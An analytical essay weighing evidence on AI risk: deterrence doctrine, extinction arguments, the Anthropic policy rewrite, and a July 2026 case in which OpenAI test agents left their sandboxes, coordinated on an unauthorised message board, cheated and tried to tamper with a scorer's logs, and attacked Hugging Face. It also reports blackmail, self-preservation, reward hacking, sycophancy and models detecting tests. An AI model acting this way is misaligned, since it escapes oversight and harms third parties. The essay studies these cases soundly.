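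RAND researchers have proposed alternatives that make different predictions. Mazarr's *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence* recommends mutual restraint, reassurance and resilience instead of threats of preventive war. Frelinger and Mueller's *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (2026) recommends making the companies, computers and infrastructure behind AI more resilient, which they hope would deter conflict without disrupting American progress.

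Both camps draw on the Cold War, but they disagree about whether protecting data centres is stabilising. MAIM's supporters compare it to missile defences, which threatened to leave one side invulnerable. Frelinger and Mueller compare it to developments that made the nuclear rivalry more stable, which plausibly include submarines that could survive a first strike. If a country protected its data centres, threats and sabotage from its rivals would support MAIM, while a calm decision by those rivals to protect their own would support the alternative.

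### Does the nuclear analogy hold?

Wildeford and Delaney list seven features that made nuclear deterrence work. Each side could recognise an attack, see it coming and know who had launched it. Its weapons would survive to retaliate, and the retaliation would get through. The weapons stayed under their owners' control, and both sides understood all this. Wildeford and Delaney conclude that for AI, recognition, visibility, attribution and shared understanding are missing, and that survival, successful retaliation and control are in doubt.

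Hendrycks and Khoja call this the wrong standard. Nuclear deterrence depends on retaliation after an attack, but under MAIM a state acts before its rival finishes the project. The state does not need a surviving arsenal, and it does not matter whether the victim can identify the saboteur. They compare MAIM to the continuing American effort to stop Iran from developing nuclear weapons.

This answer deals with several of the objections, but it also means that the decades without nuclear war, which are ambiguous evidence anyway, lend MAIM little support. Its closest precedents are then preventive attacks, such as Israel's 1981 strike on an Iraqi reactor. The comparison with Iran is also awkward, because if the United States has to keep disrupting a programme, its threats have not persuaded the other side to stop.

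A formal model explains why retaliation might matter more than Hendrycks and Khoja allow. Tan (2025), in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, imagines two states that are racing to deploy an AI system as capable as people. Deployment costs I. With probability π the system is safe, and the state that deploys it first wins a prize worth V. Otherwise it causes a catastrophe that costs each state D. In the simplest version the loser gets no share of the prize, so the payoffs are

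going first = πV − (1 − π)D − I

letting the rival go first = −(1 − π)D

Subtracting one from the other leaves πV − I as the advantage of going first. D cancels out because a state suffers the same harm from a catastrophe whoever causes it. Each state will therefore deploy whenever V is greater than I/π, however large D is.

Suppose that π is 80%, V is 40, I is 10 and D is 200. A state that goes first expects to lose 18, and a state that lets its rival go first expects to lose 40. Both would lose nothing if neither deployed the system, but each prefers losing 18 to losing 40. If D doubles to 400, the losses become 58 and 80, and going first is still better by 22. Tan calls the range in which states deploy a system despite expecting a loss the "suicide region", and it grows as the catastrophe gets worse.

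In the nuclear version, π is the chance that a first strike destroys the enemy's arsenal before the enemy can retaliate. A state that waits survives with a payoff of about zero, because its own ability to retaliate keeps the other side from attacking. It should strike only if πV − (1 − π)D − I is greater than zero, so D now stays in the calculation. With the original numbers, striking loses 18 and waiting loses nothing, so the state waits. A more destructive war makes it even less willing to strike.

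Tan attributes the difference to the lack of a second strike, since the loser can no longer punish a state that has a safe and overwhelmingly powerful AI system. The result also depends on the assumption that waiting offers no protection, because the rival will deploy an equally risky system anyway and both states will suffer equally if it fails. If a state could wait without anyone deploying the system, its payoff would return to zero and D would matter again.

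Reliable sabotage would give states that option. Tan's model leaves sabotage out, so it does not refute MAIM. It shows what could happen if sabotage failed, and so how much MAIM depends on the claim that sabotage works.

The assumption that a rival will race regardless is also open to challenge. In *Against racing to AGI*, Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025) accept that racing might make sense against an opponent who was certain to race, but they find that certainty implausible. They argue that a state can influence its opponent's choice through cooperation and perhaps through carefully designed deterrence. Tan also describes a RAND model by Abraham, Kavner and Moon of the choice before a race begins, in which mutual restraint is stable if the harm from dangerous AI exceeds the advantage of being first. Tan's own model covers a race already under way.

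Tan also finds that inspections can make a race safer or more dangerous. Early in a race, proof that a rival is far behind lets the leader take more care. Near the end, a state that learns its rival is about to finish may rush out an unsafe system in self-defence. Tan's remedy is to share the prize, since an equal split between winner and loser would leave neither with any reason to hurry.

### What has happened so far

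MAIM's supporters and critics disagree about how governments will act. The table compares their expectations with events up to October 2026. The expectations are partly inferred, because neither side has published a list of predictions.

| Evidence | If MAIM describes the world | If its critics are right | Events |
|---|---|---|---|
| Speed of progress | Rivals notice dangerous advances in time | Advances surprise them, or are too gradual to trigger a response | R1 surprised American officials in 2025; by 2026 AI coding agents had a crucial role in building AI |
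| Gap between countries | A widening gap causes alarm | The gap stays small, or theft closes it | China was about six months behind in 2022–2025, and its leading firms increasingly released their models openly |
| Espionage and sabotage | Spying, then sabotage if a state bids for dominance | Spying, but little sabotage or only brief delays | Both countries appear to monitor each other; no confirmed sabotage of a leading AI project appears to be public |
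| Official statements | Warnings against a bid for superintelligence | Leaders treat AI as an ordinary contest to win | Donald Trump proclaimed "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!"; China did not yet appear bent on racing |
| Talks | Governments discuss red lines and inspections | No talks, or talks without verification | The two countries agreed to an AI dialogue in September 2026 |

The pace of AI progress does not clearly favour either supporters or critics of MAIM. Rendall and colleagues argue that the work of AI coding agents may be an early stage of AI improving itself. A supporter can reply that people still direct the research, so nobody has crossed the line, while a critic can reply that a state would cross it in small steps like these. The narrow gap with China is ambiguous too. It gives China less reason for alarm, which helps explain why there has been no sabotage, whether or not China would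 attack if the gap widened.

The official statements are more informative. In 2024 a commission that advises the US Congress recommended a programme on the scale of the Manhattan Project to acquire human-level AI. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum note that the US government's 2025 AI plan had "Winning the Race" in its title. Leaders who already expected a bid for dominance to provoke sabotage would have reason to avoid such language. But American officials may have meant ordinary commercial and military competition, or the two governments may have exchanged warnings in private. The statements are therefore some evidence against the claim that MAIM "already describes" the world, but hardly any against the claim that it may apply soon.

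The September agreement came after a summit between Trump and Xi Jinping. Axios reported it in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026), and the American announcement also included a channel for discussing AI incidents. Supporters of MAIM had recommended talks of this kind, but two governments might also talk because they fear accidents, or because both want to look responsible. The talks would become evidence for MAIM if either side used them to name an AI project it would not tolerate, or to demand inspections under threat of sabotage.

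### Three explanations for the lack of sabotage

In April 2025 MIRI asked why, apart from export controls on chips, there were not yet any visible threats or sabotage aimed at stopping AI progress. There are at least three possible answers. States may have been deterred from bidding for superintelligence in a way that would provoke an attack, their rivals may not yet be alarmed, or their rivals may be alarmed but unable to do much about it. The lack of sabotage is likely under all three, so by itself it barely helps to tell them apart. Citing it as proof that MAIM works repeats Netanyahu's mistake of treating quiet from Hamas as proof that Hamas was deterred.

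If a state sabotaged a rival's AI project, supporters of MAIM could say that the state had responded as the doctrine predicts, but the attack would also show that fear of sabotage had not restrained the rival. Sabotage alone would therefore neither confirm nor refute the doctrine. Supporters should say beforehand whether they would count an attack as a success for the doctrine or a failure of deterrence.

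The explanations make different predictions about what happens when a country is clearly ahead and one of its developers becomes able to fully automate its research.

| Explanation | What the developer's country does | What the rival does |
|---|---|---|
| Deterred | Holds back or accepts inspections because it fears sabotage | Prepares attacks and makes its readiness known |
| Not yet alarmed | Goes ahead | Learns of the project and treats it as ordinary competition |
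| Unable | Goes ahead | Protests and makes threats, or tries sabotage that achieves little |

A rival that could attack but feared nuclear retaliation would also protest and then do nothing. To distinguish fear from inability, outsiders would need to know what the rival's cyber forces could do or what its leaders had said in private.

The most damaging evidence against MAIM would be that a country knew about a rival's recursion and left it alone for months while the gap between them grew. Hendrycks and Khoja write that disruption would "clearly be warranted" in such a case. Suppose the chance of such inaction is 10% if MAIM is right and 60% if its critics are. The likelihood ratio is then one to six, and someone who began with 50% confidence in MAIM should end with about 14%. MAIM's supporters would have to define a recursion in advance, including how little human direction it involves and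 how long it must last. Otherwise they could decide afterwards that it had not been a real recursion.

That evidence might come too late to be useful. An earlier sign would be a government or company that could automate its research but chose not to. But it might hold back because it feared losing control of the system, because customers wanted something else, or because its computers were busy. From outside, all of these would look like deterrence, and a government that was deterred would have little reason to tell its rival that the threat was working.

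## Can claims about the danger of advanced AI be tested in time?

Evidence that comes too late is a problem for MAIM, and a worse one for the claim that advanced AI could cause human extinction. Kovarik, van Merwijk and Mattsson (2024), in *Extinction Risks from AI*, point out that nobody should test this claim directly unless they are already confident that it is false. Gathering indirect evidence can be dangerous too, because it typically requires building powerful AI. The people most willing to run the experiment will therefore tend to be those who are already confident that the claim is false. Kovarik and his co-authors asked whether a theoretical model could help settle the question instead.

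### Why extinction is hard to model

Goodhart's law is that when a measure becomes a target, it stops being a good measure. If a government pays schools by exam results, for example, teachers may drill pupils for the exam and teach them less. Kovarik and colleagues formulate an extreme version for AI, Extinction-level Goodhart's Law, under which almost any goal someone could specify would lead to human extinction if a system pursued it to the extreme. They take no position on whether the law is true, and it leaves open whether any real system could pursue a goal that far.

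The argument for the law has four steps. People cannot specify exactly what they value, because concepts such as happiness are hard to define in physical terms. A system with a slightly wrong goal has reason to use almost anything around it as raw material. People need their surroundings to survive, and the system has a reason to remove them because they might try to stop it. Finally, restrictions will not hold a powerful enough system, because it can persuade people to act for it, copy itself, disable the restriction, or do something nobody foresaw.

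A model can only test this argument if it contains the things the argument is about. If someone claims that a rocket will miss the Moon because the Moon moves, a model with a stationary Moon cannot show whether he is right. By the same reasoning, Kovarik and colleagues list what a model of AI extinction needs:

1. The things people care about must not be basic building blocks of the model. If the AI simply chooses between actions labelled "help" and "harm", the model has assumed away the difficulty of telling them apart.
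2. The AI must be able to alter or dismantle almost anything.
3. Human extinction must be a possible outcome.
4. The AI must have at least one of the four ways around its restrictions.
5. The model's designers must have tried to represent reality. Chess is a good model of a game of chess and a poor one of a medieval war.

The boat-racing game CoastRunners fails the third condition. *A Review of the Evidence for Existential Risk from AI* (Hadshar, 2023) describes how OpenAI trained an AI agent to play the game and rewarded it for hitting targets along the course. The agent never finished the race, because it scored more by going round in circles, crashing and catching fire. Researchers call it reward hacking or specification gaming when a system does what the scoring rule rewards instead of what its designers wanted. The game illustrates the first step of the argument well, but its worst possible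 outcome is a wrecked boat, so it cannot show whether a badly specified goal would lead to extinction.

For a rigorous proof, experts must also work out the AI's best strategy and show that it is the best. They can do this for simple games and some forms of poker, but not for the real world. Each of the five conditions seems to make a model harder to solve, so a model that met them all might be too complex for any proof. Experiments might require ever more powerful AI. Kovarik and colleagues conclude that the risk of extinction might be invisible to current scientific methods whether or not it is real.

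They have not proved that a solvable model is impossible, and they suggest that researchers could make progress by splitting the question into smaller ones. If they are right, though, we would expect to have no proof that AI is dangerous and no proof that it is safe, whichever is true, so the lack of either proof should not reassure or alarm anyone.

### The charge that the theory predicts nothing

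The best-known recent argument that advanced AI would cause human extinction is *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), a book by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who lead MIRI. They argue that developers cannot choose what an AI system will want. Training rewards certain behaviour, and the preferences that produce it may lead the system to act quite differently once it has more power. They compare training to natural selection, which gave people a taste for ice cream that would have been hard to predict. In their view, a superintelligent system would kill everyone as a side effect of pursuing preferences unlike ours.

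In *Unfalsifiable stories of doom*, Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu (2025) call the theory that advanced AI will kill everyone closer to theology than to science. They have a stake in the answer because they founded the AI company Mechanize, and their essay opens by noting that critics expect their work to destroy the world. They ask what the theory predicts about weaker systems trained by the same methods, without requiring a hostile superintelligence as proof, and they find no clear prediction. They add that millions of people use AI every day in situations that never came up in training and rarely, if ever, catch it plotting to kill everyone.

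Yudkowsky and Soares reply that friendly behaviour is weak evidence, because developers train a model until it behaves that way. Barnett and colleagues answer that one could say the same of anyone. In their example, a coworker who brings home-made cookies to the office might be planning to poison everybody, but this is implausible without specific evidence.

The comparison with a colleague is a good reply to anyone who treats friendliness as a sign of hostility. But we trust colleagues partly because we know a lot about people, very few of whom are poisoners. An AI model, unlike a colleague, has been adjusted for months until it seemed friendly. How much its friendliness should reassure us depends on how often training produces hidden aims, which the two sides disagree about. Today's systems could not kill everyone if they tried, so the absence of plots to do so is likely whichever side is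 right.

Barnett and colleagues also reject the comparison between training and natural selection. Evolution changes only genes, which contain far less information than a brain, while training adjusts every connection in a network. They think training is more like a child's upbringing. A person raised in a culture that condemns lending at interest, for example, will predictably condemn it too. One commenter on their Effective Altruism Forum essay objected that developers adjust all those connections through a fairly simple scoring rule, which gives them little fine control. Researchers can test this part of the dispute now by training models on known data and checking how well they can predict the models' behavior in unfamiliar settings.

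### Six observations and two readings

In an online appendix to the book, Yudkowsky and Soares list six cases that they think fit a theory of "alien drives". Barnett and colleagues reply that all six look human. Both sides mostly judge the list as a whole, so the table shows how each reading might apply to each case.

| Observation | Read as alien drives | Read as human drives |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 blackmailed, schemed and left itself messages | It had aims that its developers did not intend | People scheme and blackmail |
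| Several models chose to kill a person to preserve themselves in an invented scenario | Staying in operation helps with almost any aim | People kill in self-defence |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet regularly cheated on coding tasks | It pursued the score, not a working program | Students cheat in exams |
| xAI's Grok made antisemitic statements and called itself "MechaHitler" | Friendly behaviour was a thin layer that came off easily | Hitler was a person |
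| ChatGPT became extremely sycophantic after an update | It pursued approval at the user's expense | People flatter one another |
| Chatbots drove some users to delusion, psychosis and suicide | It kept doing what training had rewarded, whatever the harm | People manipulate one another |

The two sides compare the alien-drives theory with different rivals. Yudkowsky and Soares compare it with the claim that AI is easy to make nice, and the six cases do count against that claim. Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu compare it with the view that AI systems have human-like drives. The cases hardly help to decide between those two theories, because a model that learned from human writing will probably express any aim in a human way. A persistent aim with no human counterpart would be better evidence for alien drives. A serious search that found no such aim would be evidence against the alien-drives theory.

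Like the studies of failed deterrence, the list contains only failures, so it cannot show how often AI systems misbehave. Barnett and colleagues say that such behaviour is rare. Rare failures are tolerable as long as people can recover from each one. Human-like drives would not be entirely reassuring either. A commenter on the forum said that a superintelligent human would also be likely to cause a disaster, simply by having preferences that others do not share.

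More examples of this type are unlikely to end the dispute. Koçak, Puranam and Truong (2026), in *Why They Disagree*, used language models to break down what guests on Lex Fridman's podcast said about AI risk into facts, forecasts, causal claims, definitions and values. They then compared more than 7,000 pairs of arguments about extinction, each with one argument from an optimist and one from a pessimist. Causal claims and forecasts accounted for about two-thirds of the basic disagreements. Claims about current facts made up 39% of the premises but only 19% of the disagreements. The guests on one podcast are not a fair sample of experts, but the result fits the argument over the six cases, where neither side denies that the events happened.

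### Can a claim be untestable and true?

If the claim that superintelligence will kill everyone can't be tested, neither can the claim that it won't. Untestability is therefore a reason to be less confident in both claims, not to reject one and accept the other, and a book whose title leaves so little room for doubt can fairly be criticized as overconfident. Hadshar reviewed the evidence in 2023 and thought it hard to be extremely confident either that AI systems seeking power against their developers' wishes would pose a large existential risk or that they would pose none.

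Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne, in *AI Survival Stories*, turn the demand for evidence on the optimists. They describe four ways in which humanity could survive, each with its own difficulty:

- AI never becomes powerful enough to threaten humanity, although progress has been fast and well funded.
- Humanity bans the dangerous research, although each country and company has reasons to continue.
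- Powerful systems have goals that lead them to spare us, although they would compete with us for resources.
- People reliably detect and disable dangerous systems, although very powerful systems would demand almost perfect reliability.

An optimist has to believe in at least one of these four survival stories. Suppose each has the same chance of saving us if those before it have failed. To bring the total risk down to 1%, that chance must be about 68%, since 0.32⁴ is about 0.01. Cappelen and colleagues think that ruling out any significant risk takes unreasonable confidence. A 68% chance for each story does not seem unreasonable in itself, but it is a substantial claim, and few optimists defend it story by story. Dividing survival into separate stories may also make it look too likely, as detailed scenarios misled Tetlock's foxes. A sceptic could similarly make extinction look unlikely by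 dividing the path to it into many steps.

### Does the decisive test come too late?

Yudkowsky and Soares argue that there is no decisive test because engineers can test their methods only before an AI system is able to kill everyone, but the methods have to work after that point, on the first try.

Barnett and colleagues doubt that the boundary is so sharp. They compare AI with Microsoft, which nobody could easily shut down but which could not take over the world. They argue that AI systems will pass through a similar middle stage, in which they can resist control in some circumstances but not others, and that people will be able to see problems and correct them. Yudkowsky and Soares reply that if people tried to enslave dragons, it would not matter much how slowly the dragons grew up, because once grown they would act together to kill their owners. Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu object that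 dragons do not exist, so the story is not evidence of anything.

A system that would turn on people only if it expected to win would behave exactly like a safe one until then. Its good behaviour would not be evidence of whether it was safe, however long the period of gradual progress lasted. Gradual progress helps only if some dangerous systems are impatient, careless or badly informed enough to reveal themselves early. That seems likely, since current models make many mistakes, but the systems that reveal themselves may not be the ones that matter most.

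### Were earlier predictions borne out?

Some people who worry about AI point to predictions that came true, and two of these can be checked against their original wording. In *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (2016), which Hadshar quotes, Dario Amodei and colleagues called reward hacking "likely to become more common as agents and environments increase in complexity". Developers have since found it in far more complex systems, including the model that cheated on coding tasks. In a 2022 experiment that Hadshar also cites, more capable agents departed further from their designers' intentions, sometimes very suddenly. The prediction was therefore right about the direction of change, but it didn't specify how fast or when it would happen.

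The prediction was also fairly safe. The commenter who made this objection on the forum cites a 1998 experiment in which researchers rewarded a simulated cyclist for riding towards a goal but forgot to penalise it for riding away. The cyclist rode in circles around its starting point. People who built such systems had known about this problem for years, so the prediction counts for little by Lakatos's standard.

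The other prediction came from an AI researcher interviewed in 2023, who thought that "current systems are not goal-directed enough to show real power-seeking" and that more capable ones would probably be somewhat more goal-directed. The researcher was very uncertain and gave no threshold. That same year, Hadshar found no public example of an AI system seeking power against its developers' wishes. AI agents, which carry out long tasks with little supervision, have since become much better at pursuing a goal over hours or days. Whether they seek power is less clear, and depends on how one classifies events like those of July 2026.

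Neither prediction came from Yudkowsky and Soares, and neither implies that everyone will die. The predictions support the broader view that AI systems pursue what training rewards, even when developers wanted something else. Barnett and colleagues add that Yudkowsky and Soares foresaw neither language models nor how easy it would be to make them behave in a friendly way. If so, this should count against Yudkowsky and Soares as much as a correct prediction would count in their favour.

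### What would refute the optimists?

Barnett and colleagues have their own doctrine, which is that developers make AI safe the same way engineers made cars and aircraft safe, by releasing successive versions and fixing the problems that appear. Their evidence is that OpenAI's models became far more controllable between GPT-1 and GPT-5 without anyone discovering a general solution to misalignment.

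Their doctrine is not easy to refute either. Its supporters can credit earlier fixes when a model behaves well, and say the process has found another problem to fix when it misbehaves. Only a failure too large to fix would clearly contradict the doctrine. To make it testable, supporters would have to say how soon developers will notice serious problems and whether fixes will last. It would count against the doctrine if problems kept returning in stronger models, if victims noticed them before developers did, or if fixes taught models to hide their behaviour.

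### The attack on Hugging Face

In July 2026, OpenAI agents taking ExploitGym, a test of hacking skill, broke into a real company, Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and data sets. Two employees of METR, an organisation that measures what AI systems can do, investigated with the chief scientist of Redwood Research, an AI safety group. They spent a total of six days on OpenAI's premises and published METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026).

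Each agent was supposed to work alone in a sandbox, a closed-off computing environment, but about 1,200 of them exchanged more than 70,000 messages on an unauthorised board, and about 700 joined an attack on Hugging Face. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Greenblatt, 2026) reports that within four hours the agents had found a way to cheat on every task in ExploitGym. They then spent several days trying to make the automatic scorer accept the cheats, and tried to tamper with its logs. METR concluded that the agents attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scorer worked, not to steal the answers.

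The evidence about motive has limits. According to noze's *The METR investigation into the OpenAI and Hugging Face incident*, 7% of the transcripts the investigators examined were fakes. The agents also did not all reason alike. A reader of *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning* on the forum LessWrong quoted the record of one that recognised the attack as malicious and refused to take part. Another reader criticised OpenAI for demanding very restrictive terms, and wanted investigators to have the access and editorial independence of official air-crash investigators.

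The cheating does little to show which view is right. In November 2025 Barnett and colleagues named reward hacking among the most plausible future risks, and people who fear extinction expected it too. The scale is harder for the optimists to explain, because someone who thought serious misbehaviour was rare would not have expected more than half of the agents to join a break-in. But the agents were in contact and could copy one another, so their behaviour is much weaker evidence than 700 separate decisions would be.

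Yudkowsky and Soares's theory did not clearly predict the attack either. They expect AI systems to develop strange preferences, whereas these agents seem to have been pursuing a high score, which is close to the goal they were given in the evaluation. The attack better fits the argument that Kovarik and colleagues analysed. The agents had a flawed goal, found ways around their restrictions, and tried to interfere with the system assessing them, though nothing close to extinction followed. The attack still surprised the investigator Ajeya Cotra, who studies such risks professionally and called it a "major warning shot" in Planned Obsolescence's *The Hugging Face attack surprised me*.

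As an invented example, suppose that people who fear AI would have put the chance of such an incident by the end of 2026 at 30%, and people who trust in fixes would have put it at 10%. The likelihood ratio is then three in favour of the fearful view, so a reader who had given that view a 10% chance of being right should raise it to 25%. Unless each side publishes its actual estimates before the next incident, both can choose them afterwards to suit their case.

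The timing is better evidence about the doctrine of finding and fixing problems. According to OpenAI's technical report on the incident, Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July, three days after it ended, and OpenAI worked out only on 20 July that its own agents were probably responsible, so the victim noticed before OpenAI did. But people did find the problem, and OpenAI was able to contain the agents, allow an investigation and change its practices, as optimists expect in the middle stage.

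Whether the fix works will matter more than how the problem was discovered. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations* reports that METR wants investigators to ask whether particular training runs reinforced the misbehaviour and whether the developer's countermeasures would reliably remove the cause. If investigators found the source and the behaviour did not return in stronger models, that would be good evidence for the optimists. METR also wants to know whether the agents would have done something worse in other circumstances, which bears more directly on the fear of extinction. METR thinks a full investigation could take weeks or months.

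### When a model knows it is being tested

Developers test their models for dangerous behaviour before release. A good result is less reassuring if the model can detect that it is being tested, because it could behave well only during the test.

Suppose a safe model passes a test 99% of the time, and a dangerous model that does not recognise the test passes 20% of the time. A safe model is then about five times as likely to pass as a dangerous one, so an observer who started at 50% should become 83% confident that a model that passes is safe. Now suppose the dangerous model recognises nine tests in ten and always behaves well in those. It passes 92% of the time overall, the ratio falls to about 1.08, and a pass raises the observer's confidence only to 52%. A failure is still informative, because the safe model fails 1% of the time and the dangerous one 8%, so one failure should cut confidence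 from 50% to about 11%.

Awareness of being tested can also make a model look worse than it is. If it takes an invented emergency for fiction, it may play the villain even if it isn't inclined to act that way in a real one. This is a reasonable doubt about the scenario in which several models chose to kill someone. Knowing that it is being assessed also doesn't always make a model behave well. The agents in ExploitGym were trying to find out how the scorer worked, and this led them to attack a real company.

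Developers can make tests more realistic or monitor models in ordinary use. Both help, but a capable model might also notice that it is being monitored. As models get better at recognising tests, the same pass rate becomes weaker evidence of safety, and an improving safety record may partly reflect that better recognition.

### Testing the steps instead of the outcome

Nobody can run an experiment on extinction, so *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (Sienicki and Sienicki, 2026) proposes measuring the steps that would lead to it. Researchers can estimate how often people detect a specified dangerous behaviour in time, how often they can stop it once detected, and how often essential services survive or recover after a specified disruption. For each estimate, they have to state which tasks and systems they studied, for how long, and what counted as success. Detection is timely only if people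 can still respond effectively. By this standard, OpenAI's discovery came too late to protect Hugging Face, although it may have helped to prevent further attacks.

Suppose monitors detect 90% of dangerous acts in time, and staff can stop 80% of those. Together they stop 72% of the acts, and the other 28% go ahead. Raising detection to 99% would still let about 21% go ahead, because staff would still stop only 80% of the acts detected. Even very good safeguards can fail if a system makes enough attempts. If each attempt has a 99% chance of being stopped, the chance of stopping all of 100 independent attempts is only 37%.

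This approach lets people with opposing views about extinction agree on what to measure. Someone who thinks the problems can be fixed should expect detection and intervention to keep up as models become more capable, while someone who fears extinction should expect them to fall behind. Either prediction could turn out to be wrong years before any catastrophe.

But much would remain untested. Sienicki and Sienicki warn that results from current systems may not carry over to more capable ones, and that recovery from a local incident does not show how likely civilisation would be to recover from a global one. The steps can also fail together, for example if the monitors and the emergency services depend on the same network. A study that lasts a few years cannot show that a loss is permanent. The measurements could also miss a gradual loss of control, in which people hand over decisions to AI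 systems one by one until they can no longer take them back, with no single incident for a monitor to detect.

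## Why did AI companies rewrite their safety policies?

In September 2023 Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, published its Responsible Scaling Policy, a set of rules for what it would do as its models became more dangerous. It was the first frontier safety policy. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by Williams and Freund of the institute GovAI, reports that eleven other companies have since adopted something similar. In February 2026 Anthropic described what it had hoped the policy would achieve, graded the results, and replaced the policy with a very different one.

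A company may rewrite its safety policy because it has learned something about the risk, or because the old policy had become too burdensome to keep. The new text can look much the same either way. Checking what evidence about risk the company had when it made each change helps to distinguish the two reasons.

### Four hopes and their grades

The policy grouped safeguards into AI Safety Levels, or ASLs. ASL-3, for example, is mainly meant to stop people with modest resources and expertise from using a model to make chemical or biological weapons. Anthropic described ASL-2 and ASL-3 in detail but left the higher levels largely undefined, because it did not yet know what more capable models would require. *Responsible Scaling Policy: Version 3.0* (Anthropic, 2026) lists four effects the company had hoped the policy would have.

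| Hoped-for effect | How it was meant to work | Anthropic's verdict in February 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Pressure inside the company | Staff would treat safeguards as requirements for launching a model | Worked: Anthropic built better filters against weapons questions and activated ASL-3 safeguards in May 2025 |
| A "race to the top" | Other companies would adopt similar policies, and laws might follow | Worked: OpenAI and Google DeepMind did so within months, and California, New York and the EU began to require published frameworks |
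| Agreement about the risks | A model that reached a threshold would provide evidence to persuade other companies and governments | Mostly failed: tests did not show clearly whether models had reached the thresholds |
| Help from governments | Governments would see the danger by the time the safeguards became too hard for one company | Had not happened: governments moved slowly and gave priority to competitiveness |

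Anthropic published these hopes and its grades for them at the same time, so hindsight may have shaped the list. But it marked two of the four as disappointments, which a company that only wanted to flatter itself would not have done.

The two hopes that came true did not depend on good tests, because staff can work towards a published target and other companies can copy a policy even if nobody can tell when a model has reached a threshold. The third hope depended on tests that would convince outsiders, and the fourth on governments willing to act.

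Even the successes were mixed. Holden Karnofsky, who led the rewriting at Anthropic, writes in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (2026) that he thinks the policy made Anthropic's models much harder to "jailbreak" (trick into ignoring their restrictions). This took cooperation from many departments with other priorities, and he doubts they would have cooperated without a public goal. He is unsure whether the result was worth the effort. He also worries that the focus on preventing theft of the models' weights drew attention away from many small, dull improvements to general security.

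### The zone of ambiguity

Anthropic's models now pass most of the biology tests that it can run quickly and easily. Anthropic says it can therefore no longer argue strongly that the risk from a given model is low, but passing these tests does not show that the risk is high either. Anthropic calls this the "zone of ambiguity". It activated its ASL-3 safeguards in May 2025 because it could no longer make a good enough case that the risk was low. Karnofsky writes that nine months later it still had no compelling evidence that the risk was high.

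A randomised trial published in February 2026 tested whether AI models help novices with laboratory work. The Carnegie Endowment had suggested a similar test with human experts. Of the 77 novices who had AI help, four (5.2%) completed a core sequence of laboratory tasks, compared with five of the 76 (6.6%) who worked without it.

The trial had too few successes to rule out a large effect. Its result is about 2.6 times as likely if AI help made no difference as if it doubled a novice's chance of success, when each hypothesis is given the underlying success rate that best fits the result. Someone who began by thinking the two hypotheses equally likely should end up about 72% confident that the help made no difference. That is useful evidence, but few people would want to rely on it to dismiss the risk of a biological weapon.

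The trial also used models from mid-2025, and developers had released more capable ones by the time it was published. Anthropic gives this as a reason why such studies in general leave it uncertain. It writes that it supported "an extensive wet-lab trial" with ambiguous results, but does not name the trial. The description fits the published trial, but Karnofsky, writing on 24 February, called the results of Anthropic's randomised trial "forthcoming", so they may not be the same trial.

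The threshold for automating AI research was also ambiguous. Under the old policy, once a model could do all the work of an entry-level researcher at Anthropic, the company had to make a case that it had dealt with the risks of misalignment. On 10 February 2026, Anthropic decided that its newest model, Claude Opus 4.6, had not reached this threshold. But the company admitted on its page of policy updates (2026) that ruling out that a model had reached it was becoming harder and required more subjective judgements than it would like. Two weeks later, the new policy dropped the threshold.

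When Anthropic was unsure about biological risks, it had applied the stricter safeguards anyway. This rule was sensible while the safeguards were practical. At the next level, nobody knew how to build some of the safeguards in time, so the same rule would have required Anthropic to stop whenever it was unsure.

### What version 3 dropped and added

Anthropic had described the old policy as a public commitment not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without adequate safeguards. Version 3 removed this language. It kept the existing safeguards but changed what Anthropic promised to do in future.

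| | Old policy | Version 3.0 |
|---|---|---|
| If safeguards are not ready | Anthropic would pause training and release | No general pledge to pause, though it would delay in two situations that depend on competitors |
| Planning ahead | Required safeguards for two levels beyond current models | Safeguards for the next level only |
| Theft of a model by a state | Stronger security required at higher levels | Stronger security recommended for the whole industry |
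| Automated AI research | Two thresholds, the first at the work of an entry-level researcher | One threshold, at roughly a doubling of the pace of AI progress |
| Public goals | Mostly the required safeguards themselves | A Frontier Safety Roadmap of dated but non-binding goals |
| Public reporting | Mainly about new models and their safeguards | A Risk Report every three to six months, which also covers some models used only inside the company |

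Anthropic's old pledge always allowed exceptions. According to Williams and Freund, the first version let the company loosen its restrictions only in an extreme emergency, such as a reckless competitor being about to cause a global catastrophe. The second version widened the exception to cover any competitor that was about to pass a threshold without equivalent safeguards. Under the old policy, however, Anthropic started from strong safeguards and could weaken them if competitors did not match them. It now starts from weaker safeguards and promises stronger ones only if competitors adopt them or if it has a clear lead.

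Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), which took effect in July, states when the company would still have to delay. If Anthropic is clearly ahead of its competitors, it must make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained before proceeding. If every competitor at the frontier can make such an argument, Anthropic must match their safety. Both commitments apply only to a "highly capable" model, defined as one that could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, or that has helped to double the pace of AI progress. Anthropic itself decides whether a model qualifies, and it must judge its competitors' safety from outside.

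Anthropic has also kept changing the definition of the threshold. In April it said that doubling researchers' productivity would not count unless overall progress also doubled. In July it added that the threshold would not be met if AI sped up research but other factors slowed it down, leaving the pace of progress unchanged. Anthropic says the threshold is meant to capture the start of rapid self-improvement and "has proven difficult to operationalize". This may be true, but it is hard for outsiders to check whether models have crossed the threshold if the company keeps redefining it as they get closer.

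### Why Karnofsky wanted the change

Karnofsky helped METR develop the idea of responsible scaling policies in 2023 and wrote the Carnegie Endowment's report on if-then commitments. He says he never expected the policies to bring about a long voluntary pause. He wanted them to create urgency inside companies, try out practices that laws could later require, and build agreement about the risks.

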